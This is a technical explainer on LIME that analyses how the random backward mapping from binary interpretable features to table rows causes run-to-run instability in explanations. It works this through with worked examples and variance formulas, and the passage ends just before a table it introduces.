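# Random mapping from interpretable features back to the original input as a cause of unstable explanations

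## How does a local surrogate explain a prediction, and why does it use two representations of the data?

Explainable artificial intelligence is research that tries to make the outputs of complicated machine-learning models understandable to people. Many of its methods treat the model as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs, because a person cannot inspect its workings or would learn little from the millions of numbers inside. A surrogate is a much simpler model that imitates the black box. A local surrogate imitates it only for inputs similar to a chosen one, such as one patient's record, and a person reads the explanation of that prediction from the surrogate.

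The best-known method of this kind is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). "Model-agnostic" means that the method only needs to query the model. In the paper's opening example, a model predicts that a patient has the flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for that prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. More than 21,000 papers had cited the work by January 2025, according to *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME's many variants.

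### Two representations

A model's input features are rarely easy for a person to interpret. An image classifier takes three colour values for every pixel, and a text classifier often takes embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent words. A table of weights on these numbers would explain very little. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore describe the same input in two ways. The original representation is the data in the form the black box accepts. The interpretable representation is a vector in which each position records whether a recognisable property of the explained input is present (1) or absent (0). The explained input has all of its own properties, so its vector is all ones.

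The surrogate works on ones and zeros, but the black box accepts only original data, so the method needs a mapping in each direction. The forward mapping converts original data to the interpretable representation, and the backward mapping converts a vector of ones and zeros to an input that the black box can process.

The choice of properties limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No list of present and absent image patches can explain this label, because the tone belongs to the whole picture.

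### From a sentence to a set of weights

If a black box scores how positive a review is, LIME explains its score for the review "The food was not good" in these steps.

1. Describe the input by interpretable features. Here each word is a feature, and the review becomes (1, 1, 1, 1, 1).
2. Sample variations by switching some of the ones to zeros at random, for example (1, 1, 1, 0, 1).
3. Turn each variation back into a real input. The vector (1, 1, 1, 0, 1) becomes "The food was good".
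4. Query the black box with that input and record its output.
5. Give each variation a weight, larger the closer it is to the explained input.
6. Fit a sparse linear model (one with few non-zero coefficients) that predicts the recorded outputs from the ones and zeros.
7. Read its coefficients as the influence of each word.

Steps 3 to 6 amount to one weighted least-squares problem:

$$\hat g=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}\pi(z'_i)\,\Bigl(f\bigl(h(z'_i)\bigr)-g(z'_i)\Bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

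Here $z'_i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ sampled vectors of ones and zeros. The function $h$ is the backward mapping, so $h(z'_i)$ is a real input and $f(h(z'_i))$ is the black box's output for it. The surrogate $g$ comes from a family $G$ of simple models, usually linear ones, $g(z')=w_0+w_1z'_1+\dots+w_{d'}z'_{d'}$, where $d'$ is the number of interpretable features. The weight $\pi(z'_i)$ shrinks with the variation's distance $D$ from the explained input, typically as $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$ with width $\sigma$. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalizes complexity.

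The 2016 paper has $f(z)$ where this formula has $f(h(z'_i))$, and mentions only in passing that one recovers $z$ from $z'$. Knab and colleagues write the mapping explicitly as a function of the explained input and the binary vector. This difference in notation matters when $h$ can return more than one answer.

Ribeiro and colleagues limit the surrogate to $K$ features by making the penalty $\Omega$ infinite for any surrogate that uses more. Solving the resulting problem exactly is intractable, so they first select $K$ features with Lasso, a regression whose penalty drives many coefficients to zero, and then fit the coefficients of those features by least squares.

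Suppose a black box returns 1 if a review contains "good" without "not", and 0 otherwise. A five-word review containing both words has only 32 variations under word deletion, so one can query them all. With equal weights, least squares gives "good" a coefficient of 0.5, "not" a coefficient of −0.5, and the other three words zero. If each deleted word instead multiplies a variation's weight by one quarter, the coefficients become 0.2 for "good" and −0.8 for "not". These are closer to the black box's behavior near the actual review, where deleting "not" raises the output from 0 to 1 and deleting "good" changes nothing.

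### Images and table rows

For an image, an algorithm first divides the picture into segments of similar neighbouring pixels, called super-pixels. With four segments, the vector (1, 1, 0, 1) stands for the picture with its third segment covered. Segments are covered rather than removed because image classifiers cannot process a picture with missing pixels, and the colour of the cover can change the prediction. In *Interpretable representations in explainable AI* (2024), Sokol and Flach took a photograph that a network classified as an Eskimo dog with 84% probability, divided it into 11 segments and covered all but one. The probability was 78% when they filled each covered segment with its own average colour, and 15% when they used black. But once the user has chosen the segments and the colour, each vector corresponds to exactly one picture.

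"Present" is harder to define for tables, so the usual representation takes two steps. Discretisation cuts each numerical feature into ranges, called bins. Binarisation then records only whether a value falls in the same bin, or the same category, as the explained row's value. Bins are used because requiring an exact match works for categories, such as a country, but works badly for numbers. If the explained product has 70 g of sugar per 100 g, then 0 g and 100 g would both count as "not 70".

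*bLIMEy* (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019), which splits LIME into exchangeable modules, uses the example of a row with the values (4, 2). The first feature has the bins "below 2", "2 to 7" and "above 7", and the second has "below 0" and "0 or more". Other rows then translate as follows.

| Row | After discretisation | After binarisation |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 2), the explained row | 2 to 7; 0 or more | (1, 1) |
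| (6.5, 30) | 2 to 7; 0 or more | (1, 1) |
| (1, 2) | below 2; 0 or more | (0, 1) |
| (9, 2) | above 7; 0 or more | (0, 1) |
| (9, −3) | above 7; below 0 | (0, 0) |

Choosing one bin for each feature defines a cell, a box in the space of possible rows. This example has six cells but only four binary descriptions, because binarisation gives "below 2" and "above 7" the same value.

A table column such as age is already readable, and Sokol and Flach regard the interpretable representation as optional for tables. They consider it useful when the question is how the presence of some characteristic affects the prediction. Sokol and colleagues add that it also puts all features on one scale, which is necessary for comparing the coefficients of a linear model.

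The 2016 paper dealt with text and images, and the version for tables comes from LIME's public software. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the software's defaults. The software divides each numerical feature at its quartiles into four bins that each hold a quarter of the data. For each of 5,000 samples, it picks one bin per feature with equal probability, records 1 if the bin matches the explained row's and 0 otherwise, and draws a number from each chosen bin. By default, it uses the ridge regression penalty, which discourages large coefficients, instead of a hard limit on the number of features. With 5,000 samples, the result is practically the same as ordinary least squares.

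A coefficient in a table explanation is easy to misread as a slope. For the row (4, 2), the first coefficient concerns the difference between having $x_1$ somewhere from 2 to 7 and having it anywhere else. It carries no information about moving from 4 to 5. Garreau and von Luxburg derive a formula for the coefficients that LIME approaches with many samples, and when all samples weigh the same it simplifies to

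$$\beta_j=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x)\mid z'_j=1\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x)\mid z'_j=0\bigr],$$

the average black-box output over sampled rows inside the bin of feature $j$, minus the average over sampled rows outside it.

### Locality, fidelity, soundness and stability

Locality is how closely the sampled inputs surround the explained input. Tabular LIME scatters its samples over the whole range of the data and relies on the binary coding and the weights to restore locality. A sample's default weight depends only on how many of its features fall outside the explained row's bins, so a row just across a bin boundary counts as different even if it is numerically very close. With the default width as Garreau and von Luxburg give it, even a sample that misses the explained row's bin in every feature keeps a weight of $e^{-2/3}$, about half that of a perfect match. Narrowing the width puts nearly all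 the weight on samples whose vector is all ones, and the surrogate degenerates into a constant, as Garreau and von Luxburg describe in *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), their first analysis of the method.

Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the black box's outputs near the explained input. A common measure is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the black box's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. For the toy review with equal weights, $R^2$ is two thirds. The black box gives 0 for the review itself, while the surrogate gives 0.25 with equal weights and 0.04 with the steeper weights.

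An explanation is sound if it is true of the black box. The equal-weight coefficients would lead a reader to conclude that "good" raises this review's score, but the score stays at 0 without the word. In *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2020), Sokol and Flach define soundness as truthfulness to the underlying model and suggest measuring it by comparing the two models' outputs, which makes it very close to fidelity. A more direct test needs a black box for which the experimenter already knows which features it uses. Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers that used at most ten words for any review, and LIME recovered over 90% of those words. They ran this test on text, where each vector maps back to one input.

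An explanation can have high fidelity and still be unsound. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, ran LIME on a classifier of scanned documents with nine ways of segmenting the page. The highest $R^2$, 0.57, came from treating each block of text as one segment and the rest of the page as another. They then masked the segments in the order of importance LIME gave them, which should make the classifier's confidence fall quickly if the explanation is sound. On their scale, where lower is better, this segmentation scored 0.36, the worst of the nine. Text blocks alone had almost the same $R^2$, 0.56, and scored 0.03.

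Stability is how little an input's explanation changes when someone reruns the method with the same settings. Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) use this definition in *Statistical stability indices for LIME* and check whether repeated runs select the same features and give them statistically equal coefficients. LIME's robustness to sampling noise depends heavily on the set-up, although Ribeiro and colleagues had expected the proximity weights to make it fairly robust. In the document experiment, the average rank correlation between reruns ranged from 0.43 for one standard super-pixel algorithm to 0.98 for a plain four-by-four grid. Stability also does not guarantee fidelity. The other standard super-pixel algorithm was far more stable than the first (0.79 against 0.43) but had a lower $R^2$ (0.22 against 0.39).

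Much of the literature also uses "stability" to mean whether slightly different inputs receive similar explanations. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) measures this with a local Lipschitz estimate, essentially the largest ratio of change in the explanation to change in the input among neighbouring points. Knab and colleagues put both meanings under one heading. Sokol and Flach call the rerun property "stable" and the neighbouring-input property "consistent", while Telnoff and colleagues use "consistency" for reruns.

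The distinction matters because a change in the input can be a good reason for a change in the explanation. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree that splits at 3 on its second feature. Inputs with 2.99 and 3.01 go down different branches, where the tree may use different features, so a correct explanation should differ too. In a rerun, the model and the input are the same, so any difference must come from the explanation method. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) tests this by running each method 50 times on every data point and measuring how much the distributions of the features' scores overlap. Tabular LIME can be stable when the input changes but unstable across reruns. Garreau and von Luxburg show that, in the limit of many samples, its explanation depends only on the explained row's cell, so moving the row within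 the cell changes nothing, but two ordinary runs on an unmoved row still disagree.

Part of that disagreement arises because each run samples different vectors of ones and zeros, which affects text and images too. For tables, the backward mapping $h$ is a second source. Many rows share one interpretable description, so $h$ picks one at random, and two runs with identical vectors can send the black box different rows and record different outputs. Sokol and colleagues identified this step as a cause of randomness that earlier studies of LIME had observed but not located, and Sokol and Flach argue that it can also reduce fidelity and soundness. The problem is to establish how the random draw affects the coefficients, how much of the measured instability it causes compared with ordinary sampling, and what is lost by fixing the draw, averaging over it or avoiding a backward mapping altogether.

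## Why can a table row not be recovered from its interpretable description?

A binary vector carries too little information to identify the table row it came from, because the forward mapping for tables discards information in two steps. Discretisation removes the differences between values in the same bin, and binarisation then removes the differences between all bins other than the explained row's.

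### Two losses of information

Sokol and Flach illustrate both losses with a grid of nine cells, formed by dividing two features into three bins each. Suppose the features are a loan applicant's age and yearly income, and the applicant whose prediction is being explained is 40 and earns $35,000. The cells then have the following binary vectors, with age first.

| | Income below $20,000 | $20,000 to $60,000 | Above $60,000 |
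|---|---|---|---|
| Age below 30 | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| 30 to 50 | (1, 0) | (1, 1), the explained cell | (1, 0) |
| Above 50 | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |

The vector (1, 1) covers one cell, (1, 0) and (0, 1) cover two each, and (0, 0) covers four. Each cell contains many exact ages and incomes. These counts are the same wherever the explained applicant falls in the grid, because each feature has one bin that gives a 1 and two that give a 0. The applicant's position only affects which two bins a 0 groups together. For this 40-year-old, a 0 for age groups the youngest applicants with the oldest.

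In general, if feature $j$ has $b_j$ bins, the number of cells behind a binary vector $z'$ is

$$\prod_{j:\,z'_j=0}(b_j-1).$$

LIME's default quartiles give each numerical feature four bins, so each zero in the binary vector leaves three possible bins. Ten such features form 1,048,576 cells but only 1,024 binary vectors, and the all-zero vector alone covers 59,049 cells. Most sampled vectors have many zeros, because a sampled bin matches the explained row's bin only about one time in four. A typical sample of ten features has seven or eight zeros, and therefore 2,187 or 6,561 possible cells.

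Finer bins, such as LIME's optional deciles, reduce the first loss but increase the second. The table below shows this in bits, assuming that every bin holds an equal share of the data. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds.

| Bins per feature | Values that get a 1 | Bins behind each 0 | Bits in the bin label | Bits left after binarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
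| 2 | 50% | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 25% | 3 | 2.00 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 10% | 9 | 3.32 | 0.47 |

A 1 locates a value more precisely with ten bins than with four, but nine values in ten then get a 0, which rules out only one bin.

Binarisation loses nothing when a feature has only two bins or two categories, since a 0 then leaves one possibility. Sokol and Flach give an example with four bins on the horizontal feature and two on the vertical one. They choose the bins to follow the black box's decision boundary, and the explained table row lies in the second cell of the top row of the grid. A 0 for the horizontal feature groups the other three cells in the top row, of which the black box classifies one as red and two as green. Discretisation had separated the classes, but binarisation mixes them again, so a table row drawn for this vector can belong to either class.

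The first loss can look small among the rows that a data set already contains. When Sokol and Flach divided real data at the quartiles, the 506 rows of a Boston house price data set occupied 441 different cells, and the 442 rows of a diabetes data set occupied 428. Most rows therefore had a cell to themselves and could be looked up from it. But there are far more possible cells than recorded rows, so an explainer that samples cells at random will mostly draw empty ones and have to make up rows for them.

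### Why there is no inverse

Let $\varphi$ be the forward mapping, which takes a row $x$ to its binary vector. An applicant aged 40 with $35,000 and one aged 45 with $50,000 both have the vector (1, 1). An inverse would have to return both applicants from the same vector, and a function returns only one value for each input. So there is no function $h$ for which

$$h(\varphi(x))=x\quad\text{for every row }x.$$

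This is true of every many-to-one mapping. A weaker condition is possible, however:

$$\varphi(h(z'))=z'\quad\text{for every binary vector }z'.$$

The row that $h$ returns only needs to have the properties recorded in the vector. Mathematicians call such an $h$ a right inverse. Fixing one representative row for each vector is enough to build one. For example, (0, 1) could always map to a 25-year-old who earns $35,000. The same vector then gives the same row in every run.

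A random backward mapping can also meet the weaker condition. It assigns each vector $z'$ a probability distribution over all the rows with that vector, and draws a row from this distribution each time it maps $z'$ back. A fixed representative is the special case in which one row has probability 1.

The loss of information therefore forces the designer of an explainer to choose among the rows that share a description, but the choice need not be random. The literature often conflates these two claims. Sokol and Flach (2020) write in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* that reversing the representation "requires random sampling" because the forward mapping is not one-to-one, and they repeat in their 2024 paper that it requires sampling. Random sampling is the usual procedure, but a many-to-one mapping does not make it necessary. It is still useful because choosing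 a single row leaves all the others that map to the same vector untested.

### Drawing a row from a binary vector

According to Sokol and Flach (2020), going from the interpretable description back to a table row involves two random choices, one for each loss. The example below shows this for the loan applicant and the vector (0, 1).

1. Choose a cell. The 1 fixes the income bin at $20,000 to $60,000. The 0 leaves two age bins, below 30 and above 50, and the procedure picks one at random, say above 50.
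2. Choose a value inside each bin, for example an age of 57 and an income of $48,000. Sokol and Flach suggest drawing from a normal distribution fitted to the training data in that cell.

A categorical feature, such as country of residence, needs only the first choice, because picking a category already determines the value.

The second choice applies to ones as well as zeros. The vector (1, 1) means that both features are in the explained applicant's bins, but the draw could return a 33-year-old who earns $58,000. For text and images, the all-ones vector always maps back to the original input. For tables with numerical features, it generally maps to another row in the same cell, and the black box may give that row a different output.

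### How LIME's software does it

LIME's software produces similar rows, but it draws the bins first and derives the ones and zeros from them. In `lime_tabular.py`, it draws each bin with a probability equal to the bin's share of the training rows, about a quarter for quartile bins. It stores the ones and zeros in one table and the drawn bins in a second, then replaces each drawn bin with a number from inside it. The software sends the second table to the black box and fits the surrogate to the first. The first sample is an exception because it is the explained row itself, with its exact values.

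LIME does not need to infer which bin a 0 stands for, because it keeps the bin it drew during sampling. It reverses part of the forward mapping only when it replaces bins with numbers, using the function `undiscretize`. Categorical features need no such replacement, so LIME passes the drawn category directly to the black box. For a table with only categorical features, LIME therefore performs no random reversal, although a 0 can still stand for many categories.

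Sokol and colleagues explain that the software starts by drawing bin labels so that a value cannot be placed in two bins at once. This could happen if every bin had its own position in the vector and the sampler switched these positions independently, producing a vector such as (0, 1, 1).

The draw inside the bin takes place in the file `discretize.py`. For each bin $k$, LIME stores the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $s_k$ of the training values in it, together with its lower edge $l_k$ and upper edge $u_k$. For the outermost bins, the outer edges are the smallest and largest training values. The new value $X$ comes from a truncated normal distribution:

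$$X\sim\mathcal N(\mu_k,\,s_k^2)\quad\text{restricted to}\quad l_k\le X\le u_k.$$

This is a bell curve cut off at the edges of the bin and rescaled so that its total probability is one. Values near the bin's mean are the most likely to be drawn. If the training values are evenly spread over the bin, the standard deviation of the drawn values is about 19% smaller than that of the training values.

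A bin has zero width when at least a quarter of the training rows share a feature's smallest value. For such a bin, the function skips the draw and returns a standardised value, 0, instead of the shared value. If a quarter of the applicants were exactly 18 and nobody was younger, the black box would receive an age of 0 for that bin. The error is harmless for features whose smallest value is 0, such as many counts.

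The two orders can produce exactly the same samples. Let $p_k$ be the probability of bin $k$, and let $e$ be the explained row's bin. LIME draws bin $k$ with probability $p_k$. In the order that Sokol and Flach describe, one would first draw a 0 with probability $1-p_e$, and then choose bin $k$ among the others. If that second choice has probability $p_k/(1-p_e)$, the overall probability is

$$(1-p_e)\cdot\frac{p_k}{1-p_e}=p_k,$$

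the same as in LIME.

The difference affects measurements of how much instability the backward mapping causes. If an experimenter keeps the binary vectors fixed and repeats only the backward mapping as Sokol and Flach describe it, both the bins and the values inside them change between repetitions. An experimenter using LIME's code would naturally keep the drawn bins as well, so only the values inside them would change. The share of instability attributed to the backward mapping will usually be smaller in the second experiment, although the method is the same. In both cases the surrogate receives only ones and zeros, which don't show which of several bins produced a 0.

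### From "bijective" to "stochastic"

The description of this problem changed over several papers, and the first version contains a contradiction. In the 2019 bLIMEy paper, Sokol and colleagues require an interpretable representation to be bijective and to have a uniquely defined inverse. They then write of tables that "bijection is preserved but the inverse function is ill-defined". But a bijective mapping pairs every element of one set with exactly one element of the other, so it always has a well-defined inverse.

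The sentence makes more sense if "bijection" refers to only one part of the procedure. In that paper, binarisation means one-hot encoding, which gives each bin its own position. With three bins for the first feature and two for the second, the row (4, 2) becomes (0, 1, 0, 0, 1). Bin labels correspond one to one with one-hot vectors, but numbers do not correspond one to one with bins. The paper correctly places the randomness in the step from bins back to numbers, which draws from a normal distribution within each bin. LIME's comparison with the explained row, which shortens the vector to (1, 1), comes after the query to the black box in the paper. In both the 2019 account and LIME's code, the only loss to reverse is therefore the one from numbers to bins.

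In January 2020, Sokol and Flach's *Explainability Fact Sheets* listed "un-discretisation" as a source of instability in LIME for tables, in addition to the random sampling that affects all types of data. They describe values as drawn uniformly within each bin, but LIME's code draws them from a truncated normal distribution.

Later that year, *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* treated the comparison with the explained row as part of the representation. A 0 then no longer identifies a bin, so Sokol and Flach name two many-to-one steps, two random choices, and a "non-bijective" transformation. In the 2024 journal version, they call the forward mapping deterministic and the way back "stochastic" (random).

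The later wording is correct. "Stochastic" also explains more precisely than "non-bijective" why runs differ, because a mapping that is not bijective can still have a deterministic rule for mapping back.

### Text and images

The backward mapping is deterministic for images when the segments and fill colour are fixed, and for text when the tokenisation (the rule for splitting text into words or other units) is fixed. The explainer only has to store the order of the words in the original text, or the position and pixels of each segment in the original image.

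Tables differ from images and text because of how LIME defines absence, not because they lose more information. In an image, LIME gives absence a single meaning, such as "filled with black". This fill colour is a fixed representative in the sense described above. If "the third segment is absent" meant that the segment could contain any pixels other than the original ones, an enormous number of pictures would fit the description. For tables, LIME defines absence as "in any other bin" and does not specify which one.

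The mapping back to the original input also depends on what the model accepts. Text classifiers usually accept input of any length, so deleting a word leaves a valid input. Most models for tables need a value in every column, as Sokol and Flach point out, so the explainer cannot leave the cell blank. If the black box accepted missing values, the explainer could turn every 0 into a blank, and the mapping from zeros back to the input would be deterministic.

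Calling the mapping "bijective" is slightly too strong even for text and images. If each occurrence of a word is a separate feature, deleting either "very" from "very very good" leaves the same text. If a segment has a uniform colour, filling it with its average colour leaves the picture unchanged. In both cases, two vectors lead to the same input. This does not cause instability, because each vector still leads to only one input, and repeating the query gives the same answer.

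A deterministic mapping can still produce misleading explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that a classifier was distinguishing wolves from Eskimo dogs by the snow in the background. Sokol and Flach object that covering a snowy segment with its average colour gives an off-white patch that still looks like snow. The classifier's output may hardly change, so the explanation may understate how much the snow matters. Rerunning the method would not reveal the problem, since every run uses the same patch.

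### Random replacements

For images, the mapping from a binary vector back to a picture can also be random if segments are covered with random colours. Sokol and Flach compared eleven ways of covering segments: six fixed colours, the segment's average colour and four versions of random colour. Two of the random versions choose colours once per image and reuse them, with either one colour for all segments or one for each segment, so every binary vector still gives exactly one picture within an experiment. The other two choose new colours for each variation of the image, so the same vector can give a different picture every time.

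They tested the eleven methods on ImageNet photographs with Inception v3, a standard image classifier. They divided each picture into between 5 and 40 segments, covered a growing number of them in 100 random patterns at each step, and measured how much the probability of the original class changed. Ten methods gave very similar results. The average colour was the exception, because it hid less information, especially with many small segments.

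Random colours therefore removed information about as well as black did, whether or not the program redrew them. But these results are averages over many pictures and patterns, so they do not show whether two explanations of one picture would agree. The fill can matter a great deal for a single picture. In the photograph of the Eskimo dog, the correct class had a probability of 56% when each covered segment was given a different random colour, and 15% when the covered segments were black.

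Inpainting, in which a generative image model fills the covered area with a plausible background, can be another source of randomness. If the model samples its output, one binary vector can lead to many different pictures. Sokol and Flach consider inpainting closer to how people perceive differences between pictures, but hard to automate, because it works mainly when a segment contains a whole object.

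The same can happen with text. An explainer can ask a language model to replace "not" in "The food was not good" instead of deleting it. One run might produce "The food was really good" and the next "The food was rarely good", and a black-box sentiment model would probably score them very differently. The mapping becomes deterministic if the explainer always takes the most probable word, or generates one replacement and reuses it.

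Generated replacements can also violate the condition $\varphi(h(z'))=z'$. If "not" is removed, a language model that fills the gap may produce "not" again, so the vector $z'$ records the word as absent although the text contains it. A program can reject exact repetitions, but it would still accept "never", which means nearly the same thing.

People accept these complications because the inputs are more realistic. An image classifier is usually trained on complete photographs, so its output for a picture full of black patches may be a reaction to the patches. Removing a word from a sentence can make it ungrammatical in a way that was rare in the training data. A plausible replacement comes closer to showing how the model would respond if that part of the input were different.

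A similar argument supports random draws for tables. A 0 for age means "some age outside this bin", and a single fixed age would test only one of those possibilities. However, tabular LIME gets only part of this benefit because it draws each feature separately. It can combine the lowest age bin with the highest bin for years of work experience, even if no such person exists. LIME's guide for contributors lists better ways to sample around a table row among its open tasks, and suggests "some form of conditional sampling". This would draw each value based on the others and avoid many impossible rows, although the draws would still be random.

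## How does a random backward mapping change the explanation from run to run?

A random backward mapping $h$ converts a binary vector $z'$ to an input $h(z',e)$, where the random draw $e$ determines both the bins and the values inside them. The black box's output, $f(h(z',e))$, therefore depends on the draw as well as on $z'$. Each run uses new draws, so the surrogate is fitted to different outputs and its coefficients change even if the binary vectors stay the same.

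### An example with one feature

Suppose a black box takes a single input from 0 to 10 and outputs 1 if the input is at least 5 and 0 otherwise. The bins are 0 to 2, 2 to 7 and 7 to 10, and the explained value is 4. Because there is a single input, the binary vector has one digit. A 1 maps back to a value drawn uniformly from 2 to 7, the bin that contains 4. A 0 maps back to a value in one of the other two bins, which are equally likely to be chosen.

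Two fifths of the draws for a 1 land at 5 or above, so their average output is 0.4. The average for a 0 is 0.5, because every value from the upper bin gives 1 and every value from the lower bin gives 0. Least squares fits a line through the two averages, so the expected coefficient is the difference between them, 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1.

A single run will rarely give exactly that. With 50 samples of each digit, one run might map 17 of the 1s and 27 of the 0s to values of 5 or above, giving a coefficient of 0.34 − 0.54 = −0.20. The next might map 23 of the 1s and 22 of the 0s to those values, giving +0.02. A reader would conclude from the first explanation that a value between 2 and 7 lowers the output, but from the second that it makes almost no difference or raises the output slightly.

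The size of this scatter follows from the variance of a yes-or-no output, which is $p(1-p)$ if the output is 1 with probability $p$. That gives 0.24 for the 1s and 0.25 for the 0s. An average over 50 independent draws has one fiftieth of the variance of a single draw, so the standard deviation of the coefficient is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.24}{50}+\frac{0.25}{50}}\approx 0.099.$$

The coefficient's scatter across runs is as large as the coefficient itself. It has the wrong sign (positive) in roughly 13% of runs and is exactly zero in about another 5%. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 0.14. With 2,500 samples of each digit, the coefficient's standard deviation falls to 0.014 and the sign is almost never wrong.

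Each run uses the same number of 1s and 0s, and a straight line can pass through any two averages exactly, so all of the variation between these runs comes from the random draw in the backward mapping.

### Separating the draw from the choice of vectors

With more features, runs also differ because they sample different vectors. *OptiLIME* (2020), a paper on making LIME more stable, identifies the random sampling step as the major source of LIME's instability. For tables, this step both chooses the vectors and draws a row for each one. The law of total variance, a standard identity in probability, separates the variance due to each.

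Let $m(z')$ be the average output over all draws for a vector, and let $s^2(z')$ be the variance of the output over those draws. For the output of one random sample, the law gives

$$\operatorname{Var}\bigl[f(h(z',e))\bigr]=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}\bigl[m(z')\bigr]}_{\text{different vectors}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\bigl[s^2(z')\bigr]}_{\text{different draws}}.$$

The same law applies to the fitted coefficients $\hat\beta$. If $Z$ is the whole set of vectors that a run samples, then for each coefficient

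$$\operatorname{Var}[\hat\beta_j]=\operatorname{Var}\bigl[\mathbb E[\hat\beta_j\mid Z]\bigr]+\mathbb E\bigl[\operatorname{Var}[\hat\beta_j\mid Z]\bigr].$$

The first term is the variation that would remain if every vector returned its average output. The second is the variation that the random draw adds when the vectors are held fixed.

*Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) uses this split for linear regression in general. Its "noise" is variation in the response that the regressors do not determine. A deterministic black box has no such noise when the regressors are its own inputs, but a random backward mapping creates noise when they are the binary vectors, because the same vector can then produce different outputs.

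Without noise, fitted lines can still differ between samples, but only if the true relationship is not linear. Buja and colleagues illustrate this with two sets of five points from the same noiseless curve, which give different lines. For the same reason, explanations of text and images vary between runs even though each vector has only one outcome. For the toy review about food, the coefficient of "good" has a standard deviation of about 0.05 around its value of 0.5 with 100 randomly sampled variations.

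Both kinds of variation can occur at once in a table with two features. Suppose both features have the range and bins of the first example, and the black box outputs 1 only if both values are at least 5. The explained row is (8, 8), and the four binary vectors are equally likely.

| Vector | Average output $m(z')$ | Variance from the draw $s^2(z')$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.2 | 0.16 |
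| (0, 1) | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| (0, 0) | 0.04 | 0.0384 |

A single output has a variance of 0.2304, of which 0.1408 comes from differences between vectors and 0.0896 from the draw. Most of the variance between vectors, 0.1152, is the pattern that the surrogate is meant to capture, so it should not be counted as instability. The remaining 0.0256 is squared misfit, since the best linear surrogate misses each of the four averages by 0.16. Of these two parts, only the misfit makes the coefficients depend on which vectors a run samples.

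When all vectors are equally likely and have equal weights, the variance of each coefficient is approximately

$$\operatorname{Var}[\hat\beta_j]\approx\frac4n\Bigl(\text{average squared misfit}+\text{average } s^2(z')\Bigr).$$

With 100 samples, both coefficients have an expected value of 0.48 and a standard deviation of 0.068. The random draw in the backward mapping accounts for 78% of the variance, and the standard deviation would be 0.032 if each vector always returned its average output.

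The 78% is specific to this example, but it would be the same with 1,000 or 10,000 samples, because extra samples shrink both parts of the variation at the same rate.

### The covariance of the coefficients

The effect of the draw has an exact formula for any fixed set of vectors. Let $Z$ now be the matrix with one row $(1,z'_i)$ for each of the $n$ samples, where the leading 1 is for the intercept. Let $W$ be the diagonal matrix of proximity weights, and let $y$ be the list of outputs $y_i=f(h(z'_i,e_i))$. Weighted least squares gives

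$$\hat\beta=A\,y,\qquad A=(Z^\top WZ)^{-1}Z^\top W.$$

For tabular LIME, a sample's weight depends only on its binary vector. Once the vectors are fixed, $A$ is therefore a matrix of constants, and the only random part of the equation is $y$. The draws are independent between samples, so the outputs have a diagonal covariance matrix $D$ with the entries $s^2(z'_1),\dots,s^2(z'_n)$. Multiplying a random vector by a constant matrix $A$ changes its covariance from $D$ to $ADA^\top$, and therefore

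$$\operatorname{Cov}[\hat\beta\mid Z]=(Z^\top WZ)^{-1}\,(Z^\top WDWZ)\,(Z^\top WZ)^{-1}.$$

With equal weights, this is the formula that statisticians call the sandwich, because the same matrix stands on both sides of the variances.

If $h$ is deterministic, every $s^2(z'_i)$ is zero, so $D$ and the whole covariance are also zero. Two runs with the same vectors must then give the same coefficients. This still holds with the ridge penalty in LIME's default settings, because the penalty adds a constant matrix inside the inverse in $A$ and the coefficients remain a fixed linear function of the outputs.

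The standard deviation of the coefficients is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, so halving it takes four times as many queries. This rate follows from the covariance formula. Both $Z^\top WZ$ and $Z^\top WDWZ$ are sums over the samples, so they grow in proportion to $n$ when the mix of vectors stays the same. The covariance contains the inverse of the first matrix twice and the second matrix once, so it is proportional to $n/n^2=1/n$. As $n$ grows, the coefficients converge, though not necessarily to values that describe the explained row well.

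Sokol and Flach show that, for two features, the unweighted coefficients depend on the sample only through the number of rows behind each binary vector and the average outputs of groups of those rows. Sampling the binary vectors changes the counts, and randomly mapping them back to the original input changes the averages. Sokol and Flach use this result to show that someone could manipulate an explanation by choosing where to place the sampled rows. This is easiest when the black box outputs class labels, because all that matters is which side of the decision boundary each row falls on. A random backward mapping also moves rows across the boundary, though unintentionally.

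They also conclude that rows whose vectors are all zeros affect only the intercept. But when the surrogate fits an intercept, as LIME does, these rows affect the coefficients too. In the one-feature example, the coefficient is the average for the 1s minus the average for the 0s, and the rows with a 0 contribute slightly more than half of its variance.

### Choosing a bin and choosing a value

Another application of the law of total variance divides $s^2(z')$ into a part from the choice of bins and a part from the values inside them. If $k$ stands for the chosen combination of bins, then

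$$s^2(z')=\operatorname{Var}_k\bigl[\mathbb E[f\mid k]\bigr]+\mathbb E_k\bigl[\operatorname{Var}[f\mid k]\bigr].$$

In the one-feature example with the explained value 4, a 1 leaves only one bin, so its variance of 0.24 comes entirely from the value inside the bin. A 0 leaves two bins, and the black box's output is constant within each, so its variance of 0.25 comes entirely from the choice of bin.

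The balance changes if the explained value lies elsewhere. The next table uses the same black box and bins, with 50 samples of each digit. Each variance in the table is the sum over the two digits.

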